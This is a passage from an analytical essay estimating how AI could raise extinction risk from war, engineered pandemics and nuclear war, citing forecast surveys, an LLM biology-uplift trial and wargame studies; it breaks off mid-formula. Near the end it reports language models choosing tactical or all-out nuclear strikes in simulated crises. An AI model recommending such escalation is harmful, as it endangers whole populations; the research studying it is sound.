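The choice of measure affects which wars look worst. The Second World War had the most battle deaths in history, as Mogensen notes, but the Paraguayan War of 1864–1870 had more relative to the populations of the countries that fought. Braumoeller preferred measures that describe war as a form of human behaviour, but accepted that others might care more about its effect on public health.

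For extinction, deaths per year are closer to what matters than deaths per war, but years are not independent draws from a distribution, because one year of world war is very likely to be followed by another. Whole wars are closer to independent. With an ordinary power law, the choice between years and wars hardly changes the result (0.0122% versus 0.0124% a year). It matters much more when the fit uses only a few dozen years.

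### Modern weapons

Researchers also disagree about whether past wars are a fair guide. Clare argues that new weapons and a more connected world had made larger wars possible by the time of the Second World War, so it was not just an unlucky draw from the same distribution as earlier wars. He thinks the distribution has shifted again since then. About a third of the Correlates of War data comes from before 1900, when no army could have killed everyone.

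Grilo points out that weapons also improved a great deal between 1400 and 2000, yet the share of humanity killed in conflicts fell slightly. He admits that a different correction for missing records might reverse this trend. Even if the trend is real, it is weak evidence about the worst case, because past death tolls don't reflect weapons that nobody has used. Nuclear weapons have killed few people compared with the number they could kill. Factors other than weapons may also limit how large wars get. Public pressure to stop could grow as more people are drawn in, and armies become harder to supply and coordinate on many fronts.

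Relying too heavily on the historical record leads to bad conclusions. For example, cars and factory machines kill a tiny share of humanity each year, but that doesn't show that AI, another kind of machine, could never kill everyone. Grilo agrees, but thinks that past wars resemble future wars much more closely than cars resemble advanced AI. That seems right for conventional wars, but the resemblance is weaker for a war fought with engineered pathogens or one in which AI systems made most of the decisions.

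The risk may also have gone down, but Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the number of large conflicts since 1500. They consider the decades since 1945 too short to show a decline, because conflicts with at least 5 million deaths were 93 years apart on average. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) repeats the argument and adds that simple year-on-year comparisons underestimate the risk. Braumoeller reached a similar view of huge wars, according to the tribute *Bear Braumoeller has passed away*.

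Mogensen relays an objection to Cirillo and Taleb's test from Spagat and van Weezel. If 500 flips of a fair coin are followed by 65 flips of one that lands heads only 30% of the time, a test on all 565 flips together would probably not detect the change. A real decline in war after 1945 could likewise be hidden in a dataset that covers two thousand years, so the data neither establish a decline nor rule one out.

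### How much weight to give other models

Suppose that Grilo's far-tail fit is the best available model. It could still be wrong, and the full probability has to allow for that:

P(X) = P(X if the model is right) × P(right) + P(X if it is wrong) × P(wrong)

Grilo's model puts the probability of an extinction-level war in a given year at 9 × 10⁻¹², while Clare's estimate is 0.0124%. If we have 99% confidence in Grilo's model and assume Clare's estimate is correct otherwise, Grilo's model contributes about 9 × 10⁻¹² to the overall probability and Clare's estimate contributes 0.000124 × 0.01 = 0.00000124. The total is roughly 140,000 times Grilo's figure, and almost all of it comes from Clare's estimate, despite its 1% weight.

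| Weight on Clare's estimate | Probability per year | Probability over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.00000007% |
| 0.1% | 0.000012% | 0.0009% |
| 1% | 0.00012% | 0.009% |
| 10% | 0.0012% | 0.09% |
| 50% | 0.0062% | 0.46% |

Grilo replies that how much weight to give a model should depend partly on what it predicts. He thinks a model that predicts a high chance of extinction is inconsistent with the record of past conflicts and should get less weight for that reason. In his first study, 33 models gave yearly probabilities of around one in ten trillion or less. Adding a 34th that gave 0.02% raised the average to about 6 in a million, and he does not think one model should have so much influence. He prefers the median, which ignores how extreme the outliers are, and notes that medians have done better than averages when people combine forecasts.

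Grilo also gives a more specific reason to doubt the power law. Clare's figure implies that a year of war that killed at least 10% of humanity would have about a 15% chance of killing everyone, which Grilo considers far too high. Clare found this argument persuasive and conceded that his estimate might be about ten times too high, which would put the risk over 75 years at about 0.09%. He still thought Grilo's number was implausibly small.

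Grilo is right that models don't all deserve equal weight, and there is no special reason to trust a simple average over 111 curves from a software library. But for his own figure to hold up in the calculation above, Clare's estimate would need a weight below about one in 14 million, and the historical record can't justify that much confidence. Humanity's survival from 1400 to 2000 rules out a yearly risk of 5%, but it had a 93% chance of happening at Clare's 0.0124% a year, so it is very weak evidence against his estimate. The median has a different problem. At most one of these curves can be correct, whereas forecasters who disagree may each be partly right. If the correct curve has a heavy tail, the risk is high however many of the others have thin tails.

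Grilo calls his number a prior, a starting point to be revised in light of other evidence, and says it could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. He claims that only extraordinary evidence would justify raising it enough to give an AI, biological or nuclear conflict a decent chance of killing everyone. Clauset was more sceptical and told Grilo that nobody should trust such calculations in the extreme tail.

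### What an amplification factor would do

80,000 Hours' *Great power war* suggests that AI could increase the speed and scale of fighting. In these models, making wars m times as frequent multiplies the yearly probability of extinction by m, while making every war s times as deadly multiplies it by s^a. The table applies invented multipliers to Clare's estimate (a = 0.5) and to Grilo's fit to the deadliest 32 years (a = 4).

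| Effect of AI | Clare, over 75 years | Grilo, over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.00000007% |
| Wars 10 times as frequent | 8.9% | 0.0000007% |
| Wars 10 times as deadly | 2.9% | 0.0007% |
| Wars 100 times as deadly | 8.9% | about 7% |

The starting probability in Grilo's model is so small that even if AI made wars a thousand times as frequent, the risk of extinction over 75 years would be less than one in a million. Wars would have to be about 14 million times as frequent for the risk to match Clare's estimate.

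If wars became ten times as deadly, Grilo's estimate would be 10,000 times higher but still below one in 100,000. If they became a hundred times as deadly, it would no longer be tiny, because the worst year in his data killed about 1% of humanity and a year a hundred times worse would kill everyone. His low estimate therefore depends on AI not making war that much deadlier, and death tolls from 1400 to 2000 cannot show whether it will.

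## How much AI could raise the risk of pandemics

Researchers have tested whether AI helps people do laboratory biology and have asked experts how much it raises the chance of an epidemic, whereas nobody has measured how AI changes the frequency of wars. Nearly all of the pandemic evidence concerns diseases that people release, by accident or on purpose, rather than the natural outbreaks in the historical record.

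### The risk without AI

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated the probability of extinction from biological weapons in three ways, none of which includes an effect of AI. The first estimate comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100.

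Millett and Snyder-Beattie next considered research that makes influenza viruses more dangerous, the subject of the ten-millionfold dispute described earlier. A 2015 risk assessment estimated the chance that an accident in American laboratories would start a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1% a year. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied the result by four because they assumed only a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. They guessed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

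Their last method used a power law. For terrorism, they assumed one biological attack a year and a tail exponent of 0.5. The chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is then 5,000,000,000^(−0.5), or about one in 70,000. For war, they assumed a new war every two years and an exponent of 0.41. They also assumed biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of the wars that kill more than five billion people. For both terrorism and war, they assumed one in ten disasters of that size would end in extinction.

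| Method | Calculation | Extinction per year | Over 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 2% by 2100 | 0.02% | 1.6% |
| Laboratory research, low | 0.016% × 1/10,000 | 0.0000016% | 0.00012% |
| Laboratory research, high | 0.8% × 1/10,000 | 0.00008% | 0.006% |
| Bioterrorism | 1 × (5 billion)^(−0.5) × 10% | 0.00014% | 0.011% |
| Biological warfare | 0.5 × (5 billion)^(−0.41) × 10% × 10% | 0.00005% | 0.004% |

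The survey figure is about 150 times the highest of the calculated ones and more than 10,000 times the lowest. Most of the gap comes from q, the share of events that kill everyone. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports that people at the same conference gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill more than a billion people by 2100. That is about 0.11% a year, well inside the range for laboratory research. But their 2% chance of extinction implies that one in five of those pandemics would kill everyone, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one in 10,000. Some difference is reasonable, since a pandemic that kills a billion people is far worse than the 4 million to 80 million deaths that the risk assessment expected from an escaped influenza virus, but that alone seems unlikely to justify a factor of 2,000.

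The terrorism estimate is probably higher than past attacks support. The formula treats every attack as killing at least one person, but the data include hoaxes and threats, and only one of the 42 recorded bioterrorism incidents killed anyone. Counting only fatal attacks would lower the estimate about fortyfold. The war estimate may be too low. Under the curve with an exponent of 0.53 from the last section, wars that kill five billion people would be about four times as common as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed.

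They warn that all their figures could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The calculated figures come from historical data, so they leave out technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons, which the two researchers consider the main source of future risk. Toby Ord, who tried to include such developments, put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.01% from natural ones.

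### What experts expect AI to change

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median rose to 1.5% for a scenario in which AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The implied amplification factor is 1.5 / 0.3 = 5.

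This was one of thirteen capabilities the researchers asked about. Another was AI enabling half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, for which the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, or about four times the baseline. The experts then estimated the risk again, assuming that AI companies kept their most capable models closed and protected them against attempts to bypass their safety rules, and that major economies made suppliers of synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. The median fell to 0.4%, or 1.3 times the baseline, so these safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

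Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. Taken literally, the experts' forecast for 2028 should therefore be 1.5%.

That reading puts too much weight on the test, because experts who imagine AI passing it may also imagine AI improving in many other ways. The factor of five could include the effects of all those improvements. An AI system that passes earlier than expected, without most of the other improvements, might add less risk. The factor is also a ratio between two group medians, and the typical expert's own ratio could be different.

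The threshold of 100,000 deaths is also only one 80,000th of humanity, and one 800th of the 80 million deaths in a catastrophe that kills 1% of people. One way to estimate the risk of extinction is to assume that death tolls from these epidemics follow a power law and that AI changes only how often epidemics happen. With a tail exponent of 0.5, about one in 280 of them would kill everyone, and the risk of extinction over 75 years would be 0.08% at the baseline rate and 0.4% at the higher one. With an exponent of 1, the risks would be 0.0003% and 0.0014%. The same fivefold increase in epidemics therefore adds about 0.3 percentage points with the first exponent and 0.001 with the second, and the experts' answers about smaller epidemics don't show which exponent is closer to the truth.

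Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to estimate the factor from its parts. He considered only individuals or very small groups who might engineer a virus and cause an epidemic. His model starts with the number of people in three groups: laboratory biologists with doctorates, science and engineering graduates, and everyone else with enough resources. It then multiplies by the share who could make a virus, the share nobody would catch or stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. The final input is the number of deaths, with a central value of 2.5 million.

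Righetti then supposed that AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning an attack. The number of people able to carry one out rose elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rose only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because he assumed the newcomers were much less likely to try. He assumed that each year about 0.3 in a million of the biologists would attempt an attack, compared with 0.06 in a million graduates and 0.02 in a million of the others, even with AI's help. Biological attacks are rare, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, because the people who want to commit them rarely have the expertise.

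The model shows which judgements matter, but it can't make them more certain. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly risk is 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it, so each estimate's uncertainty is much greater than the difference between the two. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

### A laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have access to LLMs and the internet and 76 to have access to the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The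 LLMs came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

On the main outcome, success at all three core tasks, four people with LLMs succeeded (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. More people with LLMs succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), though chance could explain that difference too. They also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

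This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. With so few successes, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the odds almost two times in three. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result.

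The result still surprised most forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict it. The median forecast was a 12% success rate without LLMs and 27% with them. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, predicting 8% and 16%.

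The same people estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

The first of those medians is another reason to doubt the factor of five. AI had already matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test by the time of this survey. If that had multiplied the risk by five, the new group should have given a figure closer to 1.5%, but it gave 0.3%, the same as the baseline from the experts in the earlier study. The comparison isn't exact, because these were different people answering a slightly broader question.

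Parry and colleagues also asked what forecasters would believe if a repeat of the trial with newer models found a large effect. This links uplift to the amplification factor more directly than any other result:

| Source | Assumed effect of AI | Yearly risk without it | Yearly risk with it | Implied factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Matches the best virologists on a test | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 |
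| Williams and colleagues | Half of non-experts can make influenza | 0.3% | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| Williams and colleagues | The same, with safeguards | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.3 |
| Righetti | 10% more graduates can make a virus, plus help with planning | 0.15% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 |
| Parry and colleagues | Novices succeed 25% of the time instead of 5% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 |
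| Parry and colleagues | Novices succeed 50% of the time instead of 5% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 4.3 |

A fivefold gain in the laboratory thus corresponds to slightly more than double the risk, so the risk is multiplied by roughly the square root of the gain. If the same rule held for smaller effects, the 1.4-fold improvement in the trial would give an amplification factor of about 1.2, and the upper end of its range would give about 1.6. These are rough figures for models more than a year old, and they are much lower than the factors of five to seven, which describe AI that could do more than those models did.

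The agreement among the higher factors is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not separate measurements of the same quantity. Luca Righetti wrote one of the studies and co-wrote both another study and the report on the trial. His model also draws on forecasting data.

### What trials of novices leave untested

AI appears more useful in tests on a computer than in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of digital biology tasks. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

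People using LLMs do not always perform as well as the models do alone. On the same troubleshooting test, the latest LLMs working alone scored between 55% and 61%, while novices with LLMs scored 28% and experts scored an average of 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices apparently asked the wrong questions or failed to recognise the right answers. Hong and colleagues suggest that this also happened in their trial, and that trained biologists might gain more because they can spot bad answers and ask better questions.

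If so, a trial of novices could miss the people who matter most. In Righetti's model, without AI, someone with a doctorate in laboratory biology is ten times as likely as a science graduate to attempt an attack and twenty times as likely to be able to make a virus. Governments are more capable still. Hong and colleagues didn't test trained biologists or organised groups, so their result is weak evidence about how much AI would help a state weapons programme.

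How long the trial's result holds depends partly on why the novices failed. Many biologists think that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and can't easily get from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, which fits that view. But a later analysis of the participants' conversations by the non-profit SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, found that the LLMs often gave incorrect advice. Better models could correct that without having to teach manual skills through text. The result would then become out of date sooner than if tacit knowledge were the only obstacle.

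Some laboratory work may not need a skilled person. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, and the leading ones matched or exceeded human experts. In one demonstration, an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA. A person with access to such equipment would not need the manual skills that the trial tested.

In other respects, participants had an easier task than an attacker would. They had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they didn't have to combine their work into a single project or hide it. The success rates therefore don't measure how many novices could produce a dangerous virus on their own.

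AI developers run narrower tests before they release their models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether its Beam model helped novices more than a competitor's model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for reconstructing a known virus. Nobody carried out the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help. The trial had few participants and one result far from the rest, so it can show only that any effect was too small or too uneven to detect. A comparison between two models measures the extra danger from releasing another model, which could be close to zero even if AI as a whole had made attacks much easier.

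Reflection's trial concerned an existing virus, and OpenAI warned in 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices make "known biological threats". Extinction might require a new pathogen, since no existing disease combines the worst levels of transmissibility, lethality, resistance to treatment and global reach, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out. Righetti treats the discovery of dangerous viruses as a separate capability, and including it raises his estimate of yearly deaths from 14,000 to 50,000. Help with known viruses mainly increases how often epidemics happen, m in the formula. Help with new ones could also increase q, an effect that none of the trials measured.

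### Clancy's "time of perils"

AI may also make dangerous biology accessible sooner. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asks whether faster scientific progress would still be worthwhile if it had this effect. He assumes that science will eventually allow small groups to make viruses deadlier than any in nature, and that from then on everyone will face an extra yearly risk of death, d. He calls this period the "time of perils" and thinks AI could help bring it about by lowering the skill that biological work requires.

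He explains the trade-off with a parent who can delay science by one year. Without the delay, the child faces one more year of risk. If the child dies in that year, the grandchild is never born, so the expected cost is 2d lifetimes. But a grandchild who is born gains from that year of science. Higher income makes the grandchild's life better by a proportion x, and better health makes it longer by a proportion y. The costs and benefits are equal when

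d = (x + y) / 2

Clancy estimates x at 0.125%. For y, he attributes 56% of the steady rise in life expectancy to science, which gives about 0.26%. The break-even value is therefore about 0.2% a year. His preferred version of the full model, which covers the whole population over time, gives 0.12%.

He then derived d from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants estimated the chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least 1% of humanity by various dates, and a follow-up survey asked about pandemics that would kill 10% or everyone. Clancy converted these answers into yearly rates and multiplied them by assumed death tolls. For pandemics that kill between 1% and 10% of humanity, for example, he assumed an average of 2%.

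| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of death before the time of perils | 0.002% | 0.0075% |
| Yearly risk of death during it | 0.0041% | 0.046% |
| Extra yearly risk, d | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Yearly risk of extinction during it | 0.0002% | 0.0228% |
| Risk of extinction over 75 such years | 0.015% | 1.7% |

Even the experts' value of d is only about a third of the break-even level, so the lives saved and income gained from science outweigh the expected deaths. That conclusion holds only if extinction counts only as the deaths of the people alive at the time. If the long-term future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare, the experts' forecasts imply in one version of the model that faster science does more harm than good. Under the superforecasters' much lower estimates of extinction risk, it would do more good than harm unless the future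 is given an extremely high value. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters but says he lacks the expertise to settle the dispute. Only 14 biosecurity experts took part, and he calls the evidence for a time of perils weak.

The table implies that yearly deaths double according to the superforecasters and rise sixfold according to the experts. These increases cover the whole effect of advancing biology, with or without AI, so they are not amplification factors for AI. If AI only started the time of perils ten years early, it would add ten years of risk, or 0.002 percentage points of extinction risk on the superforecasters' figures and 0.23 on the experts'. Applying a constant factor m over 75 years would overstate AI's part in dangers that would have arrived anyway.

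Clancy adjusted the forecasts to describe a world without a radical break from past trends, such as explosive economic growth driven by AI, so his figures are least useful for the kind of AI that might change biology most.

### AI as a defence

The safeguards in the study by Williams and colleagues restrict what people can do with AI and where they can buy DNA. Some are now arriving, including new American rules on synthetic DNA orders, which Homeland Security News Wire lists among its November 2026 reports. Others look harder to achieve. The 0.4% forecast assumed that the most capable models would stay closed, but Clancy doubts that anyone can stop open versions that lack strong protections from circulating.

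AI could also help people detect outbreaks and treat the sick. The startup Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. In November 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab's tasks include speeding up the discovery of vaccines and medicines and preventing misuse.

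None of the forecasts above isolates the effect of such defences. In Righetti's model, early detection would lower the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and vaccines would lower the number of deaths. Because the model multiplies its inputs, halving both would cut expected deaths by three-quarters. Defences would have to cut expected deaths per attack by about 86% to cancel a sevenfold increase in attacks.

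Much smaller improvements could offset the extra deaths if they also worked against natural disease. Righetti estimates that AI without safeguards would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. The 1918 influenza alone killed more than 50 million people, an average of about 460,000 for each year since. If natural pandemics kill about that many people a year on average, a 3% reduction due to AI would prevent more deaths than AI added. The probability of extinction could still rise. Participants in the 2008 survey thought an engineered pandemic was forty times as likely as a natural one to kill everyone.

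## AI, nuclear war and famine

The largest famines researchers have modelled would follow a nuclear war. AI's effect on famine therefore depends in large part on whether it makes such a war more likely.

### The yearly probability of nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there are almost no past cases from which to calculate the probability of nuclear war, and most estimates come from asking people for their judgment. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* describes these estimates as "largely based on intuition" and says they range from zero to certainty.

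Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters, the largest study of its kind at the time. The median expert gave a 5% probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. If the risk is the same every year, a probability P over T years is equivalent to a yearly probability of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). For the experts, with about 21 years to go, that is 1 − 0.95^(1/21), or 0.24%.

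The table adds earlier surveys that they collected:

| Event | Who answered | Probability | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | 29% | 0.68% |
| Nuclear attack within ten years | 79 security experts, 2005 | 20% | 2.2% |
| Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 50 security experts, 2015 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 12 experts, 2022 | 8% | 0.11% |
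| The same | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 4% | 0.05% |
| More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 110 experts, 2024 | 5% | 0.24% |
| The same | 41 superforecasters, 2024 | 1% | 0.05% |
| The same | 401 members of the public, 2024 | 10% | 0.5% |

The 2015 row follows the description in their text, but their table gives 6.8% by 2030 for the same survey, or 0.45% a year, which is more than twice as high.

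The highest yearly figure is more than 40 times the lowest, partly because the figures cover events as different as a single nuclear attack and the death of a tenth of humanity. But people also disagree about the same event. The middle half of the experts' answers in 2024 ranged from 1% to 18.5%. The median expert's yearly figure implies a 17% chance over 75 years of a war that kills more than 10 million people, while the median superforecaster's implies 4%.

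The absence of such a war since 1945 can't settle how high the yearly risk is. The chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been 96% at a constant yearly risk of 0.05%, 82% at 0.24%, and still 17% at 2.2%. The ten years covered by the 2005 survey also passed without a nuclear attack, but there would have been an 80% chance of that even if the probability of an attack was 20%.

### Warning systems, submarines and decision time

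A leader warned of incoming missiles may have only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. AI could shorten that time by speeding up attacks, or lengthen it by interpreting sensor data sooner. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites James Johnson's argument that faster decisions and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling that keeps a nuclear crisis under control. He also cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more credible when it is backed by an automated system, because people then have less control over whether to carry it out. That would give governments a reason to automate even if they knew it was dangerous. Neither argument includes an estimate of how much more likely war would become.

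The survey answers can be used to estimate roughly how much errors in warning systems add to the risk of nuclear catastrophe. Williams, Karger and colleagues asked about an inadvertent detonation, in which a country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it thinks is a counterattack. The median expert gave this a 1.3% chance before 2030 and would triple their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe if it happened. At the same yearly rate, the chance of a false-alarm launch by 2045 is about 4.7%. If such a launch raises the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 15%, false alarms contribute about 0.047 × 10 = 0.47 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the 5% total.

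If AI doubled the number of false-alarm launches, the experts' estimate of the overall risk would therefore rise by about a tenth. A tenfold increase would nearly double it. The superforecasters also said that an inadvertent detonation would triple the risk, but they gave it only a 0.1% chance before 2030, so doubling that chance would raise their overall estimate by less than 1%. These calculations combine medians from different questions and assume that the launch itself would cause the tripling. Some participants may instead have raised their forecasts because such a launch would be evidence that the world was already more dangerous.

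AI could also threaten the forces that a country relies on for retaliation. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are hard to find, so a country that has them can strike back even after losing its bases on land. If AI made it possible to track them, an enemy might hope to destroy all of the country's nuclear forces in one attack, and the country might fire first for fear of losing them. Yet the median participant would not have changed their forecast on learning that these submarines had become easier to detect, which implies an amplification factor of 1. Many participants expected an effect but disagreed about its direction. The question also covered detection by any means before 2030, so the result is weak evidence about a later breakthrough due to AI.

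The survey's most direct evidence on AI comes from a question about policy. Williams, Karger and colleagues asked participants to suppose that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France agreed on how to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, and stopped using high-risk models there. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. Nobody thought it would raise the risk, and 22% of experts expected no effect. Participants had to estimate only the change in risk caused by the policy itself, unlike in the questions about false alarms and submarines.

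If the agreement removed everything that AI adds to the risk and changed nothing else, the implied amplification factors would be 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 for the experts and 1 / 0.93 = 1.08 for the superforecasters. This assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. The agreement would leave out four of the nine nuclear-armed states and all uses of AI outside nuclear command, such as tracking submarines, so AI could add more risk than these factors suggest. But AI that improved early warning or communication might reduce the risk, and the estimated effect of halting high-risk models would not include that benefit. The factors therefore show how much the two groups thought one policy would reduce the risk, rather than AI's net effect on it.

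### Language models in simulated crises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. A language model could still influence those decisions by summarising intelligence or drafting the options leaders see. Researchers have tested what models recommend in invented crises.

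Rivera, Schneider and colleagues tested five models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). All five escalated, in rare cases as far as nuclear weapons. Eight copies of a model each ran a country for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025.

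Payne set up longer games between two nuclear-armed rivals. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without knowing what the other would do. The action could differ from the announcement. To represent accidents, the game had a small chance of replacing a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell when this happened.

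Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because the accident rule escalated GPT-5.2's choices. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne points out that deadlines appeared only in particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could partly explain the difference.

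Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used single questions instead of games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concerned escalation in a crisis. Eight models answered every version of every question five times by choosing from fixed options, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. They chose to threaten or use nuclear force in between 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of their answers. Almost all of these choices were threats. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude never chose it.

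The answers were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of questions a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts but not others. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference might be good strategy, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

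The language of the prompt can change the result. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) compared prompts in several languages, with 30 runs for each combination of model and scenario. In two of the scenarios, three Claude models launched nuclear weapons in 52 of 180 runs in English but only 5 of 180 in Japanese. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every language.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results:

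| Test | What counts | How often GPT-5.2 did it |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Chose nuclear use | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | 100% of games |
| *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* | Launched nuclear weapons | 93–100% of runs |

Some of the spread is to be expected, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a long game but only one in a single question. The spread also means that none of these percentages is a fixed property of the model.

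League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found the same sensitivity in a smaller experiment. AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute and found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the goals a game sets, whereas Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie attribute it to training data full of writing about deterrence and coercion. League and Dawson ran only a few games and admit they can't tell which explanation is right. Unlike the players in Payne's games, theirs started without assigned goals and could write their own moves instead of choosing from a list.

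### Why a rate in a game is not an amplification factor

A simulation can show at most how often nuclear weapons would be used with AI, not how often without it, and only for the crises that its designers chose. Suppose that leaders without AI would use nuclear weapons in a share h of crises, that a model would recommend it in a share g, and that leaders follow whatever the model recommends in a share f and otherwise decide as before. The amplification factor is then

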